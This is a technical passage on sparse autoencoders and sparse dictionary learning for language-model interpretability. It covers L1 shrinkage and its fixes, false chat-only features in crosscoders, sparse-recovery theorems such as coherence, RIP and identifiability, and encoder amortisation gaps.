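SAE researchers met the same problem while L1 was still the standard penalty. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the one-feature result for an SAE and then looked for the effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, $d$, so a penalty weight of $c$ removes $cd/2$ from each coefficient. With their settings, $d = 512$ and $c = 0.002$, this is about 0.51, and the formula predicts that any feature weaker than that disappears, no matter how often it occurs.

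They trained an SAE on each of the model's six layers and compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original activation. In five layers the average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89, and in the last it was 0.995. This ratio is only a rough measure of shrinkage. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in their paper on Gated SAEs, an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original even if the penalty hasn't shrunk it. They instead measure the single rescaling factor that would minimise the error across all the reconstructions. By this measure too, L1-trained SAEs shrink their reconstructions, and more so as the penalty gets stronger.

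To correct this distortion, Wright and Sharkey took a trained SAE, gave each feature an adjustable scale, and continued training without the penalty while keeping the encoder fixed. Adjusting the scales alone cut the reconstruction error by 6%. Retraining the dictionary directions as well cut it by about 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between the original language model and one running on the SAE's reconstructions. When they let the encoder change too, the codes stopped being sparse.

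This experiment also tested the prediction that every feature loses the same amount of strength. The amount a feature regained had little correlation with its strength (−0.08), consistent with this prediction. But it correlated with how often the feature fired (0.57), and the correlation with strength rose to 0.38 when frequency was held fixed. The one-feature formula is therefore only a rough guide to a real SAE, where thousands of features interfere with each other.

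Later designs tried to avoid shrinkage during training. The encoder of a standard SAE determines which features are present and estimates how strong they are, but L1 is useful only for the first task. Gated SAEs therefore split the encoder into one part that switches features on or off and another that sets their strengths, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first part. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this removed the shrinkage and that Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

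JumpReLU addresses a second cause of shrinkage, which comes from the encoder. When a feature is absent, the encoder's raw output for it is usually low but not always negative, so a plain ReLU lets some false positives through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them, but also reduces every genuine value by the same amount. A ReLU encoder can therefore act as a soft threshold even without an L1 penalty. JumpReLU is a hard threshold, which sets low values to zero and leaves high ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations more accurately than Gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs.

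TopK has no penalty that could shrink feature strengths. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it avoids this shrinkage by keeping the set of active features fixed and finding the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, the strengths went up on average, as expected if L1 had pushed them down. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and went up about as much as down.

### Does shrinkage change which features are found?

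The 2024 experiments suggest that L1 does more harm than making coefficients too small. Shrinkage alone would matter little for interpretation, because a researcher could rescale the features and still have the right list of concepts. In Gao and colleagues' test, refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. In a similar test on a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1-trained SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each feature's strength. Removing the shrinkage this way explained only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. They attribute the rest to better encoder and dictionary directions.

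Shrinkage can also distort the dictionary directions. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are orthogonal, both are present at strength 1, and $\lambda = 0.8$. The penalty shrinks both coefficients to 0.6, which leaves an error of $0.4\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$. Gradient descent moves each dictionary direction by an amount proportional to its coefficient times the error, so it adds some of both directions to $d_1$. Rescaling $d_1$ to length 1 undoes the part along $d_1$, but the part along $d_2$ remains, so $d_1$ turns slightly towards $d_2$. Without shrinkage there would be no error, so $d_1$ would not turn. Inputs where $d_1$ occurs alone pull it back, so the final tilt depends on how often the two features occur together.

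Wright and Sharkey's data are at least consistent with this. When they removed the penalty and let the dictionary directions move, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.983 with the old ones. Weak features that fired often moved the most. These changes are small, though, and they started from a dictionary that had already finished training with the penalty.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) corrected for shrinkage throughout training. Their method solves for each code without an encoder, using an L1 penalty, then refits the non-zero coefficients without the penalty before updating the dictionary. The full method also discourages similar directions from being active together. To test what refitting contributes, they trained dictionaries of 12,288 directions with and without it on the language model Pythia-160M and the image model CLIP. They adjusted the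 penalty weight to keep the number of active features similar, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

| | Pythia, L1 only | Pythia, L1 and refitting | CLIP, L1 only | CLIP, L1 and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Active features | 113 | 108 | 116 | 116 |
| Variance explained | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dead directions | 9,767 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
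| Duplicate directions | 2,144 | 3,191 | 9,270 | 5,564 |
| Similarity across seeds | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The last row is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different seeds. On Pythia, refitting changed almost all the results. Without it, about 80% of the dictionary features never fired, and separate runs found mostly different directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that L1 affects only feature strengths. On CLIP, refitting improved reconstruction but barely changed similarity across seeds.

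The many duplicates complicate this comparison because near-copies give a dictionary more chances of a good match. Similarity in the refitted runs fell once Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates. The runs that also discouraged similar directions allow a fairer comparison because they had few or no duplicates. In those runs, refitting raised similarity from 0.30 to 0.81 on Pythia and from 0.70 to 0.78 on CLIP, although the number of active features was less well matched. Refitting therefore probably helps on CLIP too, but much less than on Pythia.

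The reason refitting helps is less clear, because it also allowed a smaller penalty weight, half as large on Pythia and a third smaller on CLIP. The error term in Choi and colleagues' loss has a factor of one half, so the cutoff for an isolated feature equals the penalty weight. On Pythia, this cutoff fell from 3.0 to 1.5, which lets weaker features into the code. The improvement could come from more accurate strengths during dictionary updates, from the lower cutoff, or from both. Holding the weight fixed would separate the two, but the number of active features would then probably change.

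### Features that seemed to exist only in the chat model

The clearest case of L1 producing false discoveries comes from comparing two models. A chat model starts as a base model, which only predicts text, and gets further training to act as an assistant. Researchers would like to know which concepts this training adds. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is an SAE trained on the activations of both models at once. Each input gets a single code, but every feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for the chat model's. The penalty is

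$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right).$$

Lindsey and colleagues found a distinct group of features whose base directions had shrunk to almost nothing. Such features seem to represent concepts that exist only in the chat model, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this interpretation is often wrong and identified two ways the L1 penalty causes this mistake.

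They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept, at strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and the coefficient fixed at 1, the trade-off that sets the lengths of the two directions is the same as for the two orthogonal features above, so the chat direction gets length 0.6 and the base direction gets length 0. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

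The second is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a learned feature). A concept that both models share can be described by one feature with two directions, or by a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire together. If all the directions have length 1 and the coefficient is 1, the L1 penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1)$ either way because it adds the two lengths, so it doesn't favor the shared feature. An L0 limit does, because it counts one active feature instead of two. For an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end, the L1 penalty would use the combined length of the two directions, so the penalty would be $\sqrt2\,\lambda$ for the shared feature and $2\lambda$ for the separate pair.

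The split can even reduce the number of features the dictionary needs. If the concept sometimes occurs in both models and sometimes in only one, representing it accurately takes three features: shared, chat-only and base-only. Under L1, the chat-only and base-only features can represent all of these cases with the same penalty.

To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they take its chat direction and find the multiple that best explains the base model's activations:

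$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation on input $x_i$. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The test can also tell the two mechanisms apart. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept shows up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model. After decoupling, it shows up in the reconstruction itself, because other features have supplied it.

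They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder reported 3,176 chat-only features, and 2,132 of them were false by the test, with a ratio above 0.6. BatchTopK reported 134, of which one was false. The pattern held for other pairs of models, including an already chat-tuned Gemma with further medical training and a Qwen model with further training in reasoning:

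| Model after further training | L1: new features reported | L1: false | BatchTopK: new features reported | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

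In the last two rows, BatchTopK avoids false discoveries by reporting nothing. But reporting fewer features doesn't fully explain its better record. When Minder and colleagues ignored the lengths of the directions and counted the Gemma chat features that passed a strict version of the test, with ratios below 0.2, they found 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder.

The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs fired together, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, so in some cases the two models may use the same direction for different purposes.

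In a second experiment, Minder and colleagues tested whether the reported features matter for behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. For each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features ranked as most chat-specific by the lengths of their directions, and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse.

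The L1 crosscoder had still captured much of the difference between the models. Adding all of either crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead of length, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. In this case, the L1 penalty had made it impossible to tell from the features' lengths which ones were new.

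BatchTopK is biased in the opposite direction, toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is selected over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so genuine chat-only features may be left out. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by applying the limit to each model separately. This version produced more chat-only features, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not increase.

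## When a sparse decomposition is provably the true one

In the crosscoder experiments, the L1 penalty often favoured a wrong description of the two models' activations. Signal-processing theorists have worked out conditions under which the true code is also the sparsest one and minimising L1 finds it. How much these results help with SAEs depends on which of the conditions a real network meets.

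### With a known dictionary

Suppose a researcher knows the true dictionary $D$, and an activation is exactly $Dz$ for a code $z$ with $k$ active features. If the dictionary's spark is greater than $2k$, no other code with $k$ or fewer active features produces the same activation. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions in $D$, meaning a set in which some combination of the directions cancels out. If another such code existed, the difference between it and $z$ would have at most $2k$ non-zero coefficients and would produce an activation of zero. Some set of at most $2k$ directions would then be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than $2k$.

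The three directions in the plane from the first section, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, have a spark of 3, because no two of them are linearly dependent but all three together are. The guarantee therefore covers only codes with one active feature. The two-feature code $(3, 4, 0)$, for example, produces the same vector as the one-feature code $(0, 0, 5)$.

In 768 dimensions, random directions have a spark of 769, so the guarantee would cover up to 384 active features. However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) points out that the spark is typically intractable to compute. The spark also does not account for directions that almost cancel, which make two very different codes nearly indistinguishable once there is any reconstruction error.

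Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions, written $\mu$. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

the true code is the sparsest exact code and also has the lowest L1. The proof is short. Let $h$ be any change to the code that leaves the activation the same, so that $Dh = 0$. Taking the dot product with direction $d_i$ gives

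$$h_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, h_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |h_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1 + \mu}\,\|h\|_1.$$

Any $k$ coefficients of $h$ therefore hold at most $k\mu/(1+\mu)$ of its total size, which is less than half when the bound holds. More than half of the change then falls on features that were at zero, so it adds more L1 there than it can remove elsewhere. The same limit shows that no rival code can have $k$ or fewer active features. If one did, all of $h$ would fall on the true features and the rival's features, but each of these two sets holds less than half of it.

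### The bound for a realistic dictionary

Choi and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-160M had 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions. So many directions can't all be nearly perpendicular. The Welch bound, from 1974, gives the lowest possible coherence for $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N - d}{d(N - 1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{11{,}520}{768 \times 12{,}287}} \approx 0.035.$$

The Donoho–Elad bound is then 14.8, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. SAEs of this size usually run with 32 to 128. And 14 is the figure for a perfectly spread dictionary:

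| 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions | Coherence | Active features covered |
|---|---|---|
| Spread as evenly as the Welch bound allows | 0.035 | 14 |
| Random | about 0.2 | 2 |
| Containing two near-copies | 0.9 | 1 |

Larger models help only slowly. To cover 64 active features with a very wide dictionary, an activation would need about 16,000 dimensions.

The bound is this low because it has to hold even if every pair of directions overlaps as much as the worst pair and all the interference adds up. Take 64 active features of strength 1 in the random dictionary. The worst-case interference on another feature is $64 \times 0.2$, or about 13. But a typical overlap is only 0.036, and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the typical interference is $\sqrt{64} \times 0.036$, or about 0.29. Average-case theorems, such as Emmanuel Candès and Yaniv Plan's from 2009, assume random active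 features with random signs, and cover almost every code instead of every code. For a well-spread dictionary, they allow the number of active features to grow roughly as $1/\mu^2$ instead of $1/\mu$, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor.

Another way past the coherence bound is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has it at order $s$ if, for every code with at most $s$ active features,

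$$(1 - \delta)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Dz\|_2^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|z\|_2^2,$$

with $\delta$ well below 1. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If this holds at order $2k$, the difference between two $k$-feature codes can't vanish, so they can't produce the same activation. Checking it for a given dictionary would mean checking every set of $2k$ directions, but random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k \ln(N/k)$.

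Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. They estimate that recovering the concepts would take about 920 dimensions, while reading them off with a linear function would take about 20,000. The 920 figure assumes a constant of 1, but in their simulations recovery began at a constant of about 2, which would double the number of dimensions needed. With a constant of 2, 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would support about 75 active features. This is roughly five times as many as the best coherence guarantee allows, and it is in the middle of the range that people use.

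Real networks may do worse than random ones. If related concepts have similar directions and tend to occur together, their interference adds up instead of cancelling.

### When an L1 penalty turns on the wrong feature

Donoho and Elad's result is about codes that reconstruct the activation exactly. In practice, shrinkage leaves part of the activation unexplained, and a feature that isn't present may then activate if it points in the direction of the unexplained part.

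Let $D_S$ contain only the directions of the features that are really active. Shrinkage leaves an error of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w$, where

$$w = D_S (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. An absent feature with direction $d_j$ lowers the loss by switching on if its dot product with this error exceeds $\lambda/2$. So L1 picks the right features only if $d_j \cdot w$ is at most 1 for every absent feature. (For codes that can also be negative, the signs of the coefficients replace the ones, and the absolute value of the product must be at most 1.) Peng Zhao and Bin Yu, who studied the strict form of this requirement in 2006, called it the irrepresentable condition. It doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so a weaker penalty can't fix a violation.

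In the plane example, if "mentions a cat" and "is in French" are active, then $w = (1, 1)$ and its dot product with the "is a recipe" direction is $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$, so the condition fails and L1 activates the recipe feature. In the five-direction example from the section on sparsity measures, the condition holds if the network used the three axes, because the product with $u$ or $v$ is 0.87. L1 then recovers the true decomposition and L0 does not. If the network used $u$ and $v$, the condition fails because the product with each axis is 1.15, and only L0 recovers the true decomposition.

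### When the dictionary has to be learned

SAEs have to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein showed in 2006 that both can still be unique, up to the order and scale of the directions. They assumed a spark above $2k$, exact codes with $k$ active features, and at least $k + 1$ examples, in general position, of every possible combination of $k$ features. With 12,288 features and 32 active, the last condition requires about $10^{97}$ activations. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer gave further uniqueness conditions in 2015. Under such conditions, any method that reconstructs the data perfectly within the sparsity limit must have found the true dictionary and codes.

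In 2010, Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass derived conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective, meaning that no small change to the dictionary lowers the objective. When the sparse codes are random, the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of dimensions. However, they proved this rate for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, and training may not find the true dictionary even when it is a local minimum.

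Work on SAEs since 2025 has adapted these results. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise an SAE's loss if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are true features, almost every input has only one active feature, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The three colours at 120 degrees satisfy the last condition. But at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy it, so in 768 dimensions the theorem covers at most 1,536 features.

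Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow many more features than dimensions, without knowing how many there are. Their theorem guarantees that any other dictionary that explains the same data under the same assumptions contains the true features, possibly split into several parts. It assumes:

- non-negative codes with a small, constant number of active features
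- features that are reasonably strong when present
- nearly perpendicular directions
- little co-occurrence: for $n$ features, no feature accompanies another in more than a small fraction of $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its appearances.

For 12,288 features, the threshold $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.9%. If features occurred independently with 64 active at a time, any given feature would be active in 0.5% of the cases where another was, which is not a small fraction of 0.9%. With 128 active, the rate would exceed the threshold. Related concepts in language surely co-occur far more often. The threshold also seems to matter in practice. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

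They also proved that a training algorithm can reach the true features, which is rarer than proving that the right answer is unique. This proof also assumes random Gaussian directions, features of similar frequency, and an SAE with fixed biases and outputs so small that its units learn independently. The SAE must be enormous. With three equally strong active features and units that fire on 1% of inputs, the theorem requires about a million units per true feature. In their simulations, three or fewer were enough, probably because real units don't learn independently, and once one has learned a feature, the others benefit less from learning it.

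Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study agreement between training runs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They first show that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different active features. They then prove that two SAEs will nearly agree on both dictionary and codes under four conditions:

- low reconstruction error on almost every input
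- a restricted isometry property for the combinations of features that the data actually contain
- enough variety in which features occur together
- enough variety in their strengths.

If the network built its activations from a dictionary that met these conditions, that dictionary would itself be a perfect solution, and an SAE that also met them should end up close to it. Agreement between solutions doesn't by itself show that the network used such a dictionary.

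### What the L1 objective does to hierarchies

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out what must be true of any dictionary and codes that are a local minimum of squared error plus an L1 penalty. He makes no assumption about how the data arose. His most important conclusion is that no feature in such an optimal dictionary fires only when a particular other feature is active.

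Suppose the network has perpendicular directions for "dog" and "labrador", and every labrador is also a dog. If the "labrador" direction is tilted slightly towards "dog", it supplies a little of "dog" on every labrador. The "dog" coefficient can then fall, which lowers L1 without changing the reconstruction. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the L1 penalty. The tilting can continue until one direction represents "labrador and dog" and the "dog" feature is inactive on labradors, which is an example of absorption. If both features have strength 1, the L1 for a labrador falls from 2 to 1.41.

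If some labradors occurred without "dog", reconstructing those inputs with the tilted direction would require a negative "dog" coefficient to cancel the "dog" component it wrongly adds. SAE codes can't be negative, so these inputs would help keep the true directions in place, which is why variety in the combinations is so important.

If the dictionary is wide enough, the L1 objective also favours a separate direction for each distinct mixture of features, whether or not the network treats that mixture as a unit. For example, a French sentence about a cat has a lower L1 penalty when it is represented by a single direction of its own than by separate features for French and cats.

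To see whether real SAEs satisfy his condition, Dorrell tested one trained with L1 on GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 features, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text it was trained on, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Violations are therefore a useful warning that an SAE no longer suits its data. The test can't separate true features from absorbed ones, though, because absorbed features pass it and true hierarchies fail it.

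### Are sparse features the model's true features?

The theorems suggest an argument for believing in SAE features:

1. Activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed dictionary.
2. These directions are distinct enough that small sets of them don't nearly cancel.
3. The features occur in varied combinations, including without one another.
4. The researcher has allowed the right number of active features.
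5. Training finds the best dictionary, and the encoder finds the best codes.
6. Therefore, the learned features are the true features, up to order and scale.

Researchers have only partial evidence that activations are sparse sums of single directions, and the days of the week are a known exception. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M missed about 17% of the activations' squared length, far above the near-zero error at which their theorem becomes precise. This error doesn't refute the premise, because their TopK SAEs missed 45% on synthetic data that really were sparse sums.

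Nobody can measure how distinct a network's true directions are. For learned dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues calculated how far the 80 directions most relevant to an input were from preserving lengths. A score of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries and a variant that also allows negative coefficients both scored 0.18. Adding a penalty on overlap lowered the variant's score to 0.11 with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Dictionaries with quite different amounts of overlap can therefore fit the data almost equally well, so the overlap in a learned dictionary is poor evidence of how much the network's true directions overlap.

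The premise that combinations are varied is the least plausible of the five for language. Labradors are always dogs, and Python keywords always occur in code. For pairs like these, a wrong dictionary scores better on the L1 objective than the true one, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

The right number of active features is unknown and probably varies between inputs, as the wide range of counts in Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs suggests. Most of the theorems assume a known limit on this number or one small constant. A later section covers what happens when the limit is wrong.

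### Does the encoder find the best code?

Even if the other premises hold, the encoder has to find the code in one pass. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the amortization gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to produce an optimal code for every activation and training finds the right settings.

An ordinary SAE encoder can't meet the flexibility requirement. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for any encoder that computes weighted sums and then applies a fixed function such as ReLU. They assume more features than dimensions, at least two active features, and a dictionary with the restricted isometry property, so that a better algorithm could recover the codes. With three features in two dimensions, for example, the encoder's three weighted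 sums depend on only two numbers, so they lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, and setting negative values to zero can't map that plane onto all the valid codes. The proof shows only that some codes must come out wrong, so the encoder could still be nearly right on typical inputs.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to noisy data with features that are either on or off. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is on. This limit applies to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and to BatchTopK encoders once they use a fixed threshold, but not to TopK encoders, where whether a feature fires depends on all the others.

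A wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain is more likely and the sprinkler therefore less likely, although the roof has no direct connection to the sprinkler. Statisticians call this explaining away. An encoder that computes each feature from one fixed weighted sum can't do this in general.

The random dictionary from earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose 64 of the 12,288 features are active at strength 1, and the encoder uses the dictionary directions as its weights. The encoder's sum is about 1 for each active feature and about 0 for each absent one, give or take 0.29 in both cases. But there are 12,224 absent features, and the largest of their sums will typically reach about 1.1, so no threshold separates the active features from the absent ones. An iterative solver can do better by making a first estimate, subtracting that estimate's reconstruction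 from the input, and using the remainder to correct the estimate.

### Encoder or dictionary?

O'Neill and colleagues found that better inference improved recovery of the true codes in synthetic tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. Sparse coding, which solves for each input's code, recovered the true coefficients more than 10% better than an SAE when both methods had to learn the dictionary and the codes. When the true dictionary was supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer did nearly 10% better than the standard one.

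Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the main problem to the dictionary rather than the encoder. They tested up to 10,000 features, using FISTA, an iterative solver that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, its codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones. But replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's dictionary brought no meaningful improvement, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Using FISTA to learn the dictionary as well worked for small problems. With 100 features, the correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples, while SAEs didn't catch up with more data. With 10,000 features, FISTA's correlation fell to about 0.3.

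Nelson and colleagues found the opposite pattern in synthetic data. They compared which features were active in two separately trained SAEs that allow negative coefficients. The two dictionaries were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but the overlap between the active sets was only 0.49, where 1 means identical sets. Using an iterative solver on the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.91. The overlap reached 0.997 for SAEs trained with the penalty on overlapping directions and an encoder that takes five steps instead of one.

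These findings are compatible, because a better solver helps when the dictionary's directions are nearly right but can't correct them when they are wrong. A poor encoder and a wrong dictionary also make each other worse. As Vafaii and colleagues note, the codes shape the updates to the dictionary, so a poor encoder can damage the dictionary during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't repair the damage.

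In real networks, closing the gap has had mixed effects. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues got their lowest reconstruction error with the five-step encoder, but the overlap between runs was only 0.38, compared with 0.53 for the same SAE with a one-step encoder. For the SAEs with negative coefficients and no overlap penalty, the iterative solver reduced agreement from 0.63 to 0.40. If all the other premises held, better inference should have increased agreement between runs, as it did on synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues attribute the five-step result to optimisation difficulties. Another possible reason is that these activations have many nearly equivalent sparse codes, and a simple encoder selects among them more consistently.

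Replacing the encoder with an iterative solver usually improves reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests dictionaries in which each direction has only a few non-zero entries. With the smallest of these dictionaries, the solver raised the share of the language model's performance retained after reconstruction by 0.07 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.12 on Llama 3.2 1B.

Evidence that the features themselves improve is weaker. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), as summarised by Vafaii and colleagues, found that refining the codes of a trained BatchTopK SAE improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well its features detect known concepts. Replacing the encoder entirely left more dead features in standard SAEs on Pythia, but made interventions on features more selective on Pythia-160M. David Chanin found in 2025 that SAEs trained with a greedy solver on Gemma 2 2B reconstructed better than ordinary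 ones but detected concepts worse.

Some other comparisons favour better inference. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues got 95.8% accuracy from a dictionary learned with FISTA, 94.6% from a TopK SAE and 95.6% from the raw activations. On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations of features and then use them to predict where the features fire. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both a standard SAE and an iterative method, though they suspect they trained the iterative method poorly. Good explanations don't show that the network uses the features. Researchers originally preferred simple encoders because a powerful one might extract features that the network doesn't use.

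The best results for iterative inference come from BeFOND, a method developed by Vafaii and colleagues. It has no encoder, and its features suppress one another over repeated steps. The team trained it with 524,288 features on 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations and compared it with SAEs trained on the same amount of text. Using one feature per concept, BeFOND detected concepts with 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for the best SAE. On a test of changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others, it scored 0.827 against 0.748.

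BeFOND also beat the Gemma Scope SAEs on both tests, with 160 times less training data. Iterative inference alone doesn't explain this lead, because another iterative method in the same comparison, which used a standard learning rule, scored only 75.1% and 0.685, below the SAEs. BeFOND also differs from the SAEs in that it treats features as on or off and updates rare features faster.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse coding algorithms could handle the tens of millions of features in the largest dictionaries.

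### When penalties should agree

The choice of penalty should make little difference where the premises hold. When a code is sparse enough to fall below the Donoho–Elad bound, L0 and L1 both select it from the codes that reconstruct the input exactly. Under Hillar and Sommer's conditions, any method that stays within the sparsity limit and reconstructs perfectly finds the same dictionary. An L1 penalty would still shrink the coefficients, but it selects the right features if the irrepresentable condition holds and the penalty is weak enough.

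If two penalties find different features, at least one premise of the guarantee has failed. For example, the dictionary made up of the axes and the pair $u$, $v$ has a coherence of 0.90, so the guarantee covers only one active feature, and L0 and L1 already disagree when two or three are active. Comparing penalties can reveal a failed premise without access to the true features, but it can't show which premise failed.

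Agreement between penalties is weaker evidence that a decomposition is true, because different penalties can lead to the same mistake. Minimizing either L0 or L1 labels the French sentence about a cat as a recipe. It also gives a single "labrador and dog" direction in place of the two that the network used, because this lowers both penalties.

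## What changes when only the penalty is changed

The recovery theorems give conditions under which different penalties must find the same features. Real data probably break some of these conditions, so we need experiments to find out how much the penalties disagree in practice. An ideal experiment would change only the penalty's formula and keep the data, dictionary size, encoder and sparsity level fixed, but few experiments come close to this.

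The oldest experiments used photographs. A dictionary direction learned from image patches is itself a small image, called a filter, so researchers can see what a new penalty has changed. They can also compare filters with the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which are the patterns of light and dark that each cell responds to.

### Edge detectors under many penalties

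In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained 192 filters on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. They tried three penalties. The slope of a penalty is the force with which it pushes a coefficient towards zero, and these three have very different slopes:

| Penalty on a coefficient $x$ | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 3 |
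|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\log(1 + x^2)$ | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| $-e^{-x^2}$ | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.001 |

L1 pushes all coefficients toward zero equally hard, while the last penalty barely affects large ones. All three penalties still produced qualitatively similar filters. Most were small striped patches that each detect edges at one position, orientation and scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

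Changing the penalty could have only a limited effect on the filters, because there were fewer filters than pixels. SAE dictionaries usually have many times more features than the activation has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, later studied dictionaries with more filters than the images have effective dimensions, where the penalty determines which of the overlapping filters are active.

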